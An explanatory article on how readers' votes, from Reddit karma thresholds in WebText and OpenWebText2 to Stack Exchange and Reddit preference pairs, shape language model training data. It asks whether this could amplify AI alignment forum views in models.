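# Vote-based quality filters in language model training data and the amplification of forum views on AI alignment

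## How could votes on a website end up shaping what an AI model thinks?

A vote-based quality filter is a rule that uses readers' votes on online writing to select the text a language model learns from. A language model is a program that predicts text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training one takes far more writing than its developers could read, so scores that readers have already given are attractive. The best-known example is WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI gathered from links in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma.

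LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites, also rank writing by votes. Much of that writing concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and researchers and model builders have gathered posts from both sites into datasets. If the votes favour opinions that a fairly small community settled on early, and the people who assemble training text favour highly voted posts, models might have absorbed those opinions and might default to them when someone asks about alignment. "Thinks" here means what a model tends to write, including the reasoning that many models now write out before answering.

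### How a model learns from text

Developers call the text they train on a corpus, and they count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and the habits of argument that go with a subject. An opinion that often follows a certain kind of passage becomes a likely continuation of such passages, without anyone telling the model what to believe during this stage.

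After pretraining, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for good results. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically shorter and more specialised than pretraining, with code, mathematics and sample instructions mixed into the general text.

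*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much text was used to train a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of its data and code. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining, a later stage, used 100 billion, less than 2% as much. More than a fifth of the midtraining text was again web pages, drawn only from the part of the crawl that the team rated highly. A judgement about quality can therefore affect training twice, first when pages are selected for pretraining and again when similar pages are selected for midtraining.

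### Why raw web text needs filtering

Most pretraining text is first collected by web crawlers, software that follows links and saves what it finds. The usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists Common Crawl first among sources of training text, but notes that its quality is under discussion.

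Much of it is repetition or junk. Removing only exact copies cut *CuraWeb* (2026), a recent training set, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. They then removed copies and near-copies, which left 9.7 billion.

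None of the steps so far requires anyone to judge whether a page is good. A rule about length will pass both a fluent advertisement and a careful explanation. To go further, builders need a number that stands for quality. Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as having two parts. A utility function v(x) gives each text x a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to set how many times x goes into the corpus. The method is called filtering if the count can only be 0 or 1. Larger counts let builders upsample, which means giving some text a bigger share of training than it had of the collected text. In one upsampling curve that Ettinger and colleagues show, the bottom 40% of pages by quality score are left out and the top 5% are included seven times.

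So a lot depends on v(x), which might come from a formula, another model's output, or votes.

### What karma measures

Reddit is a very large American site made up of user-run boards called subreddits. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and more upvotes make them more visible. In discussions of datasets, "karma" means the score those votes give a post or comment. Reddit also uses the word for the running total on a member's profile, which it describes as only an approximate reflection of upvotes, according to its help page as quoted in Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained*.

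Unlike Reddit, LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members with more karma. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a member with no karma and 2 points from a member with 1,000, and a "strong" vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth more. LessWrong's FAQ explains that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. Two members with 1,000 karma can raise a post's score by 4 points with ordinary votes, so a threshold of 3 means something different on LessWrong than on Reddit.

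The meaning of a LessWrong vote is also unclear. According to the FAQ, members should upvote what they want to see more of. Comments have separate buttons for agreement and disagreement. Posts don't, according to LessWrong's guide for new users, but members should still keep quality and agreement apart when they vote. How well they do this is an empirical question. Votes then affect what people read, because the front page ranks posts by karma and age, which keeps popular posts near the top for longer.

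### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practise what its members call rationality, meaning ways of reasoning that lead to true beliefs and good decisions. The site was connected with AI from the start, because Yudkowsky had already co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. According to the new-user guide, one motive for the site was the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI.

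The AI Alignment Forum is younger and narrower. It officially opened on 29 October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The LessWrong team built and runs the Alignment Forum, and the two sites share a database. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if one of the Forum's members or an administrator promotes it. At the time, only about 50 to 100 people could post to the Alignment Forum without review.

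The Forum keeps its own karma, separate from LessWrong's. According to a reply under the AI Alignment Forum's 2018 launch announcement, anyone whose work has appeared on the Forum even once can earn that karma and vote with it, whether or not they are a member. The Forum is in effect a selection of LessWrong content with a second score on each item.

Like data engineers who filter by these scores, the 2021 FAQ treats them as a mark of quality. It lists "distributed rating of quality", which it describes as peer review, among the advantages of a forum over journals and conferences. The phrase "the forum's views" needs some care, though, because the FAQ describes a shared worry with a good deal of disagreement within it. It says that misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced, but acknowledges that people in the field disagree about how hard the problem is.

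### How a vote can get into training

The crudest method is a vote threshold. The dataset builder picks a number and keeps a text if its score, or the score of a post linking to it, reaches that number. All the texts kept count equally, so one with a score of 400 gets no more weight than one with a score of 4, unless the builder also upsamples higher-scoring texts.

A quality classifier lets a small number of votes influence which pages from across the web end up in the training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of building training sets, used 200,000 "good" examples and 200,000 random web documents to train one. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers. The other half came from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The builders paired each question with its top-scoring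 answer, and kept the pair only if the answer had a score of at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments. They then trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart by their words and word pairs, ran it over the web crawl, and kept the pages that scored highest.

Those pages can get through without anyone having voted on them, because the classifier looks for wording that resembles the examples it treats as good, some of which people had voted for. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the set of good examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little that reads like an encyclopedia or a book.

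Preference data puts votes to work in a different place, in the comparisons that teach a model which of two answers is better. For *WorldPM* (2025), researchers took replies from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They subtracted downvotes from upvotes, added one point if the asker had accepted the reply, and treated any two replies with different scores as a preference. A reply with 2 points beats a reply with 1. From such pairs developers train a reward model, which assigns an answer A a number r(A). *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) sets out the usual formula linking those numbers to choices:

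P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. The assistant is then trained to write answers that earn a high reward.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used data from Reddit and Stack Exchange in this way. They trained the model that judges answers on this data first, then on smaller and more specific sets of human preferences. Researchers still build such pairs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) contrasts high- and low-scored answers from Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, and corrects for the age of answers because earlier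 ones have more time to collect votes.

An ordinary crawl doesn't use votes directly. LessWrong posts are public web pages, and a crawler can save them whether readers liked or disliked them. It may save a Forum post twice, since those posts appear on both sites, though removing near-copies should then leave one. Votes can still matter indirectly if a popular post attracts more quotations and replies elsewhere on the web.

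These routes can also combine. A LessWrong essay collected by a crawl may then have to pass a classifier like the one in *DataComp-LM*. In that case, Reddit votes on unrelated questions help determine whether the essay is kept, regardless of its own karma.

### The worry as a chain of five links

For votes to carry a community's early consensus into a model's reasoning, five things have to be true:

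1. Votes favour views that were popular early.
2. Votes decide which text the builders keep.
3. The kept text gains a larger share of training.
4. That larger share changes the model.
5. The change survives post-training and appears when the model reasons about alignment.

Early popularity and high scores could go together without any bias, for instance if the early posts were simply the best ones. But the first link requires voters to favor the established view strongly enough that good writing on the other side can't easily overcome their preference.

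The third link does not follow automatically from the second, because it depends on forum text's share of all the training text. Suppose, as an illustration, that forum posts make up 1 token in 100,000 of the raw text, and a filter keeps half of them but only a tenth of everything else. Their share rises fivefold, to 5 in 100,000. If the filter instead keeps half of everything, their share stays the same. A karma threshold applied only to forum posts could leave the forum's total share small while favoring posts on the popular side of each argument.

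Votes used as preference data skip part of this scheme, because they affect rewards during post-training, and the share of pretraining text hardly matters there. The first link must still hold, and the effect must still extend to questions about alignment, which are fairly different from programming advice.

Each link depends on the one before, so the whole chain cannot be more probable than its least probable link. If four links each have a 90% probability and one has 10%, the chain's probability is at most 10%. Even when every link is likely, the chain may not be. Five independent links at 80% each have about a one in three chance of all holding. Strong evidence for one link, such as a clean experiment in which extra text changes a model's behaviour, does not make up for missing evidence for another.

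Looking only at the end of the chain doesn't settle the question either. A model that talks like a LessWrong regular may have learned to do so from an unfiltered crawl, or from papers and news stories that carry the same ideas. It may also have looked up a post while answering, which is called retrieval and requires no training on the post. Similarly, a break at the second link would rule out the votes as the cause, but the forums could still have influenced the model in another way.

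## What did the Reddit karma filter behind WebText select?

WebText is the clearest example of the second step in that chain, where the builders use votes to choose which text to keep. OpenAI built it for GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019, and trained the model on nothing else, so every page GPT-2 learned from had passed the 3-karma threshold.

### From 45 million links to 8 million pages

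*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes serious quality problems with Common Crawl, which OpenAI could have used as training data. Earlier researchers had complained that many of its documents were mostly unintelligible, and OpenAI saw similar problems in its own first experiments. The earlier researchers got their best results by keeping only the pages that most resembled the test they wanted a model to pass. OpenAI avoided that approach because it wanted a model that could attempt tasks nobody had picked in advance. Paying people to sort through a whole crawl would have cost too much, so OpenAI relied on Reddit's members, who had been sorting web pages for years without pay.

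The team built the dataset in four steps:

1. They collected every outbound link on Reddit (a link to a page on some other site) that had at least 3 karma, up to December 2017. This gave 45 million links.
2. They downloaded the pages and pulled out the main text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which try to separate an article from the menus and advertisements around it.
3. They removed duplicates and applied some further cleaning rules, which the paper does not list.
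4. They removed every Wikipedia page. Many other datasets contain Wikipedia, including some that researchers use for testing, and a model that has already read the test material gets scores that are hard to interpret.

Slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 GB of text, or roughly 5,000 characters each. All 45 million links had already passed the karma filter, so more than four fifths of them must have been lost for other reasons. The paper doesn't give a breakdown. Many links presumably led to pictures or videos, and people often post the same page more than once.

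### Why 3 karma?

Radford and colleagues describe the threshold of 3 karma only as a heuristic indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, also mentions funny links and says the method gave better text than Common Crawl. The team gave no reason for choosing 3 over 2 or 10.

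Later descriptions of the filter no longer mention humor, though the rule hardly changed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used an extended version of WebText with the same threshold, and took 3 karma as a sign that people found a link "interesting or useful". In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues included an open copy of WebText in a much larger collection and treated net upvotes as a proxy for the quality of the linked page.

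GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language modelling benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for the threshold because the model also had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor. OpenAI's informal observations are a little more informative about what passed the filter. OpenAI found that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that were common in the data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on highly technical or esoteric material. AI alignment was probably closer to the esoteric end in 2017.

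### What the threshold ignores

Reddit users vote on a post, which here is a link with a user-written title. They can upvote it without opening the link or agreeing with the page. They may upvote a page because they think it is right, because it is absurd, or because they want others to see what a politician has just said. WebText treats all of these votes the same way. The scrape also took only outbound links, so it left out the Reddit comments, including any in which users pointed out that the page was wrong.

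The rule is also binary, so a page with 3 karma and a page with 3,000 are each included once. This partly eases the worry about consensus. If ten essays on one side of an argument score 500 each and ten on the other side score 5 each, all twenty are included, and the popular side gains nothing from its higher scores. The threshold can tilt the balance only if the less popular essays score below 3 or nobody posts them on Reddit. Once a page is included, its length matters more than its score, since a long page supplies more tokens than a short one.

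Reddit automatically counts the submitter's own upvote, so a new post starts at 1 and reaches WebText's threshold of 3 karma once other users give it just two more upvotes than downvotes. The first few readers can do this, and their votes also affect how many people see the post later.

With so few voters, luck plays a large part. If 60% of voters would upvote a page and 40% would downvote it, each deciding independently, a vote of four people must include at least three upvotes for the page to pass, which happens about 48% of the time. With 100 voters, the page needs at least 51 upvotes and gets them about 97% of the time. A page that only 40% of voters like passes 18% of the time with four voters and less than 2% of the time with 100. The threshold is therefore a noisy test of readers' opinions on a quiet subreddit and becomes fairly reliable on a busy one, but only as a test of whether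 more people voted up than down.

### The open copies

OpenAI released a subset of WebText in May 2019 but did not publish the full dataset, citing concerns about misuse of the model. On its page for the subset, OpenAI invites people who believe their work is in WebText to ask for its removal, though writers would have trouble checking whether their work is included without the full dataset.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University made an open copy of WebText called OpenWebText. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*, they took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts, removed repeated links and anything that wasn't a web page, and extracted the text with Newspaper. They then dropped non-English pages, pages more than 50% similar to another page, and those with fewer than 128 tokens. This left 8,013,769 documents and 40 GB of text, almost exactly the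 size of the original.

The two datasets match in size but may not hold the same pages. OpenAI had not disclosed its cleaning rules, so Gokaslan and Cohen had to choose their own. Their dataset card also doesn't mention a karma threshold, although OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes their dataset as a reproduction of WebText and gives the threshold of 3 as the first step in making WebText.

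OpenWebText2 is a larger version from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models and the data behind them. It covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and keeps pages in all languages. OpenWebText2 comes in two forms, which allows a rough estimate of how strict the threshold is:

| Version | Documents | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, with repeated links removed | 69,547,149 | 193.89 GB |
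| Filtered by score, with near-copies also removed | 17,103,059 | 65.86 GB |

About a quarter of the documents and a third of the text remained, so the remaining pages were longer on average. The karma threshold was one of two steps between the versions, and the published totals don't show how much each step removed. The threshold rejected at most about three quarters of the pages, and it may have rejected far fewer.

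EleutherAI also changed the scoring so that if several people post the same page, OpenWebText2 adds up the scores of all their posts and keeps the page if the total is at least 3. OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication* says that this lowers the bar for some pages and is balanced out by others that received negative scores. A page posted twice, with scores of 4 and −2, has a total of 2 and is rejected, though a rule that looked at each post separately would keep it for the 4. A page posted three times with a score of 1 each time has a total of 3 and is kept. Since every post starts with its submitter's own upvote, that page could pass because three people posted it, without a vote from any other reader.

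OpenWebText2 stores each document with the scores, subreddits and titles of the Reddit posts that linked to it. Anyone training a model on it could raise the score threshold or give more weight to pages with higher scores, instead of treating all accepted pages alike.

### The replies that went missing

A vote can admit a page to the dataset, but the extraction software, Newspaper, determines how much of its text is included. Newspaper tries to extract a page's main content, which works well for news articles. On a discussion thread, it can keep a single post and discard the rest. Many threads in an open copy of WebText have lost their replies this way, leaving only one person's opinion or question.

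OpenAI also used Newspaper, along with Dragnet, for the original WebText and the links it added in 2018, so its own datasets probably have the same gap. GPT-3's training data appears to be missing some replies too, even though most of it came from Common Crawl rather than a scrape of Reddit links. GPT-3 can still write plausible forum discussions with several participants, so the loss can't have been total, or at least it did little visible harm.

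For a forum like LessWrong, whether the extractor keeps comments could matter as much as the votes. Objections to a post usually appear in its comments, and some of the best ones get a lot of karma. If the extractor keeps only the post, a model is trained on the argument without the replies, however highly readers rated them. Supportive comments are lost too, so the effect on the balance of opinion isn't obvious, but an author's mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected.

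### How much of GPT-3's training came from these links

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI extended WebText into WebText2 by adding links from January to October 2018, again with at least 3 karma. Kaplan and colleagues reported that WebText2 contained 20.3 million documents, or 96 GB of text and 22.9 billion tokens. That is more than double the size of WebText, which already included links up to the end of 2017. Ten more months of Reddit links would not normally add that much, so OpenAI may also have changed its cleaning rules.

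*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists five sources of training text. The third column below is calculated from the second, and the last gives the number of times training went through each source.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
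| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2 held 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens in the dataset, or 3.8%, but supplied 22% of the tokens used in training, so it was upsampled by a factor of nearly six (22 / 3.8 ≈ 5.8). Training went through the average WebText2 page 2.9 times and never reached most of the Common Crawl text.

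The figures for WebText2 are slightly inconsistent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and drew 22% of them, or 66 billion, from WebText2. That is about 3.5 passes through a dataset of 19 billion tokens, or 2.9 passes through one of 22.9 billion, the size that Kaplan and colleagues reported. If the larger size is right, WebText2 made up about 4.6% of the available tokens and OpenAI upsampled it by a factor of nearly five, though the boost was large under either figure.

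The boost came from OpenAI's decision to give the whole collection more weight, though votes had determined which pages were in WebText2. Brown and colleagues say they sampled more often from the datasets they considered better, and accepted a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely) in return. Wikipedia, which has no karma, got even more passes than WebText2. Still, OpenAI's good opinion of WebText2 rested partly on the karma threshold, so the votes indirectly affected its weight. They also had some influence on the Common Crawl portion, which OpenAI filtered with a classifier trained partly on WebText.

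EleutherAI gave OpenWebText2 less extra weight in the Pile, its 825 GiB collection of text from 22 sources. That dataset makes up 7.6% of the Pile's raw data and 10% of its training mix. The recommended mix includes each OpenWebText2 page and each medical paper twice, and each Common Crawl page once.

### How a LessWrong page could get in

WebText's filter used karma from Reddit, not from LessWrong. An essay that LessWrong members loved would be missing if nobody had posted it on Reddit or if the post had stalled at 2 points, while one they voted down could be included because it was popular on a subreddit that makes fun of the site. The two audiences may well overlap, and an essay that is popular on LessWrong is more likely to be posted on Reddit. But LessWrong's preferences can reach a model through this filter only to the extent that Reddit users share them or pass them on.

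The datasets' end dates also limited which forum posts they could include. LessWrong had been running since 2009, so WebText could include more than eight years of its posts. The Alignment Forum opened ten months after the last link in WebText, too late for any of its posts to be included. WebText2 ended in the month the Alignment Forum opened, so it could have included very little from it. Posts from the older Agent Foundations Forum were eligible for both datasets. Of the Reddit-based datasets described here, only OpenWebText2 runs late enough to cover the Alignment Forum's first year and a half.

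The statistics that EleutherAI published with OpenWebText2 are totals and don't show how many LessWrong pages got in. The dataset records the domain of every page, so anyone with a copy can count the LessWrong pages, but copies have become harder to find. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_openwebtext2* marks the version hosted there as defunct because the source data is no longer available.

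Suppose, for illustration, that WebText2 contained 10,000 LessWrong pages of average length, about 1,100 tokens each. GPT-3 would have trained on about 33 million tokens of LessWrong over 2.9 passes, or about one in every 9,000 of its training tokens. If OpenAI had sampled every source in proportion to its size, the share would have been roughly one in 44,000. LessWrong essays tend to be long, so the true share per page would be higher.

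A crawler might also have saved the same essay, and OpenAI removed near-copies both within and across its datasets. Which copy survived made a considerable difference because, on average, training went through a page in WebText2 between six and seven times as often as the same page in the Common Crawl portion.

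## Where do votes still shape training data?

WebText's builders counted votes on links, but a vote threshold can also apply to text that people post on a site. For the Pile, EleutherAI's open collection of training text, Gao and colleagues took up to three answers to each Stack Exchange question, and only those with at least three upvotes. They also took code from GitHub, where programmers share projects, but only from projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They modelled the star rule on WebText.

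The threshold of 3 also appears in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues drew on 378 million Reddit posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023, and dropped comments with fewer than 3 votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes. They cited WebText as a precedent and explained that low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread and among comments likely to lead to emotionally charged arguments.

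Neither reason is that low-scoring comments are wrong or badly written. Few people scroll to the bottom of a long thread, so a good reply there may never get three votes. Objections usually come as replies, so the rule may well remove more of them than of the statements they answer. An objection that survives also loses its context, because Dolma stores each comment as a separate document. Dolma's team tried keeping threads together, but small test models did better when trained on separate comments.

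Reddit supplied just under 3% of Dolma's tokens. Most of the rest came from web pages, which Soldaini and colleagues filtered for quality with simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. They avoided quality classifiers, so votes on Reddit comments had no effect on which web pages they kept.

### From upvoted pages to the rest of the web

For GPT-3, OpenAI used upvoted pages to select other pages from Common Crawl. The team trained a classifier to distinguish a reference set from unfiltered crawl pages. The reference set included WebText, which the team treated as its stand-in for high quality, along with Wikipedia and a collection of online books. The classifier learned positive weights for words typical of the reference set and negative weights for words typical of the raw crawl. It added up the weights on a page to give a score s between 0 and 1.

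OpenAI didn't simply keep every page above a cutoff. It drew a random number for each page and kept the page if that number was larger than 1 − s. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. The probability of keeping a page works out as:

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)^α

A larger α makes the filter stricter. OpenAI chose 9 to match the scores the classifier gave WebText pages. Gao and colleagues used the same formula for the Common Crawl part of the Pile, but chose 3 because it left the amount of text they needed. The percentages below are calculated from the formula.

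| Page's score | Chance of being kept, GPT-3 (α = 9) | Chance of being kept, the Pile (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The Pile depended on Reddit more heavily than GPT-3 did. Its builders filtered crawl pages with a classifier trained on examples of "good" pages. They tried using the whole Pile as the source of these examples, then settled on OpenWebText2 alone, so every good example was a page whose Reddit posts had a total score of at least 3. The classifier kept about 24% of the crawl pages, and these made up 18% of the recommended training mix. In total, about 41% of the mix had passed either this classifier or a rule about votes or stars (OpenWebText2, the Stack Exchange answers and the GitHub code).

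Such a classifier could accept a page with no votes based on its wording alone. OpenAI had removed near-copies of WebText pages from GPT-3's crawl data, so most of the remaining pages had never passed the karma threshold. The classifier still filtered them by a version of Reddit users' taste.

A classifier that looks only at words or word pairs misses much of what the votes meant, though. Reddit users may have upvoted an essay because they agreed with it, but the classifier can't easily tell it from an essay that argues the opposite in the same vocabulary. It is much better at recognising subjects and styles. If one side of an argument were far more common in the reference set, the classifier could give some extra weight to phrases typical of that side. This effect was probably small for AI alignment, because the subject can have made up only a tiny share of WebText's 8 million pages.

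### The classifier trained on Explain Like I'm Five

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM) replaced WebText-like pages with 100,000 examples of synthetic OpenHermes 2.5 text and 100,000 top-scoring answers from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5) as its positive examples. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed basic rules against spam and repetition.

The builders kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest, which left a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. If its pages average about 1,300 tokens, as in a sample of the raw crawl, it contains nearly 3 billion pages, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 100,000 upvoted answers.

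The team compared reference sets by filtering the same crawl with different classifiers and training a new model on each filtered set. Every model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, so only the choice of pages differed. The main measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 25.

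| Reference set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-3-style mix (Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, books) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Of the reference sets, only the winning mix scored higher on CORE than using no classifier, and the set made entirely of pages that had passed a Reddit vote scored lowest. The score without a classifier comes from another experiment in the same paper, with the same training settings.

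The winning classifier also needed a strict cutoff. CORE fell to 39.8 when the team kept the top 15% of pages instead of the top 10%, and to 38.7 at 20%, hardly better than with no classifier. With better training settings, the same filter made a larger difference, raising CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3.

### Were the votes responsible?

The OpenWebText2 result is evidence against using 3 karma to define good text, at least for this purpose. However, the experiment tested pages that resemble upvoted pages, and the upvoted pages themselves could still be good training data. The team also kept 10% of pages in every case, and OpenWebText2 might have done better with a looser cutoff. They had too little computing power to measure how much results vary between runs, so a difference of a point or so may be noise. The 3.6-point gap between OpenWebText2 and no classifier is harder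 to attribute to noise.

The comparison doesn't show that votes on ELI5 work where votes on links fail. Half of the winning reference set is OpenHermes, synthetic text that nobody voted on, and the comparison doesn't include ELI5 or OpenHermes alone, so either could have produced most of the gain.

Even a good result for ELI5 alone would not show how much the votes contributed. People go to that subreddit for plain explanations, so its low-scoring answers are mostly explanations too, and a classifier trained on those might select nearly the same pages. Many CORE tasks also involve answering questions, which could favor any reference set full of questions and answers, however it was chosen. A direct test would be to train one classifier on high-scoring ELI5 answers and another on low-scoring answers to the same questions.

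Two other findings in *DataComp-LM* suggest that popularity is a weak guide to good training data. The team tried selecting pages by PageRank, which treats links from other sites somewhat like votes and gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. They divided the crawl into five groups by PageRank score and trained a smaller model on each. These models scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on CORE, below the 27.8 for a model trained on a random sample of the whole crawl. The team also found that people's judgements of quality had only limited value for choosing training data.

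The DCLM classifier only loosely meets the second condition, that votes decide which text builders keep. ELI5 scores helped choose its training examples, but those scores mostly reflect how well someone explained an everyday question and don't measure what readers of an alignment forum approve of.

### Language models take over some of the grading

Later projects have reused the DCLM classifier. *DataComp-LM* lists Olmo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, and Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, among the projects that built on its benchmark or methods. Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, used the classifier at IBM to help cut the FineWeb dataset from 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion, and IBM trained its Granite models on the result. In 2026, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*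 still described the classifier as widely used on Common Crawl but criticised it for keeping too little text about code.

IBM's team paired the vote-based classifier with a second one that doesn't use votes. Of the second classifier's 200,000 good examples, 190,000 were textbooks, stories and other documents written by a language model. The other 10,000 were web pages. To find them, the team had a larger language model grade 600,000 pages from 1 to 5 for educational value, then drew from those graded 4 or higher. The bad examples were pages graded 2 or lower.

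The grading prompt resembled one used for FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection of the FineWeb pages that seem most educational. That selection started from a language model's grades. QuRating, a related method, uses a language model to pick the better of two texts and turns many such comparisons into scores.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either kind of judge. In a test with smaller models, the *DataComp-LM* team asked a language model whether each page would be useful for training. Filtering this way gave a score of 28.6 on CORE, compared with 30.2 for the classifier trained on OpenHermes and ELI5 and 27.5 for no quality filter. The team also trained larger models on FineWeb-Edu and on its own dataset, DCLM. After 280 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3 on MMLU and the DCLM model scored 50.8. But the two models scored about the same when the team ran MMLU with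 different evaluation software, which scores whole answers instead of single letters.

Votes may still indirectly shape datasets whose builders have switched to model-written grades. The grading model learned from web text, and often from human preferences as well, and votes may have helped select either kind of data. A community's influence would be hard to trace through that many steps.

### Votes as preference data

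Votes have a more direct effect when developers use them as preference data. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this with votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and got better results from crude "good" and "bad" labels than from rankings. They labelled one answer in each pair "good" and the other "bad", then trained the model to prefer the correct label for each answer over the wrong one. They saw this as a compromise that might not be the most efficient way to learn any particular set of preferences but carried over more reliably to new ones.

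Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* describes a dataset of 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues, who built the dataset, kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one.

Suppose comment A appears at 9 a.m. and has a score of 40, while comment B appears at noon. If B has a score of 15, the builders discard the pair, because A's lead may come from its three extra hours on the page. If B has a score of 60, they keep the pair and record B as the preferred answer, because it scored higher in less time. One line of the dataset's description states the rule the other way round, but the introduction and the data fields match this version. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also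 describes the winner as the comment that received more votes without having been visible for longer.

The builders required each original post to have at least 10 points and each comment at least 2, so even the losing comment had some approval. They also took no more than 50 comments from any post, to stop a few enormous threads from dominating.

This removes the advantage of being first in a thread, but other advantages remain. SHP's builders warn that Reddit users can see a comment's score before they vote, and that a high score attracts more upvotes. A late comment that gets a few quick upvotes could overtake an older one partly for that reason. The rule also doesn't correct for opinions that a community already holds. A new comment that repeats a subreddit's long-held view may overtake an older dissenting one because members agree with it. That could matter for the 11% of pairs that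 come from Change My View, a subreddit where people argue about opinions. The dataset's description also says that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one.

The correction is far from universal. *WorldPM*, whose 15 million pairs come from Stack Exchange, describes a rule that compares only the final scores of two replies. *DataComp-LM*'s rule for ELI5 takes the top-scoring answer regardless of when it was posted, which probably favours early answers. Favouring early answers may do little harm to a classifier that learns style, but it is a bigger problem when the score is supposed to show which answer people preferred.

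### Do preferences from one forum carry over to another?

Votes on programming or cooking can affect what a model says about AI alignment only if the preferences they teach carry over between subjects. The evidence on this seems to conflict. SHP's builders warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, will predict votes poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars. But a model trained on all 18 subreddits picks the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time overall, and 65% to 80% of the time on individual subreddits.

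*WorldPM* found that preferences learned from votes on one subject carry over well to others. A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well on general tests of answer quality as one trained on votes from the whole network. On RewardBench, one of these tests, they scored 83.3 and 84.4. A model trained on the same amount of Reddit data scored 77.0.

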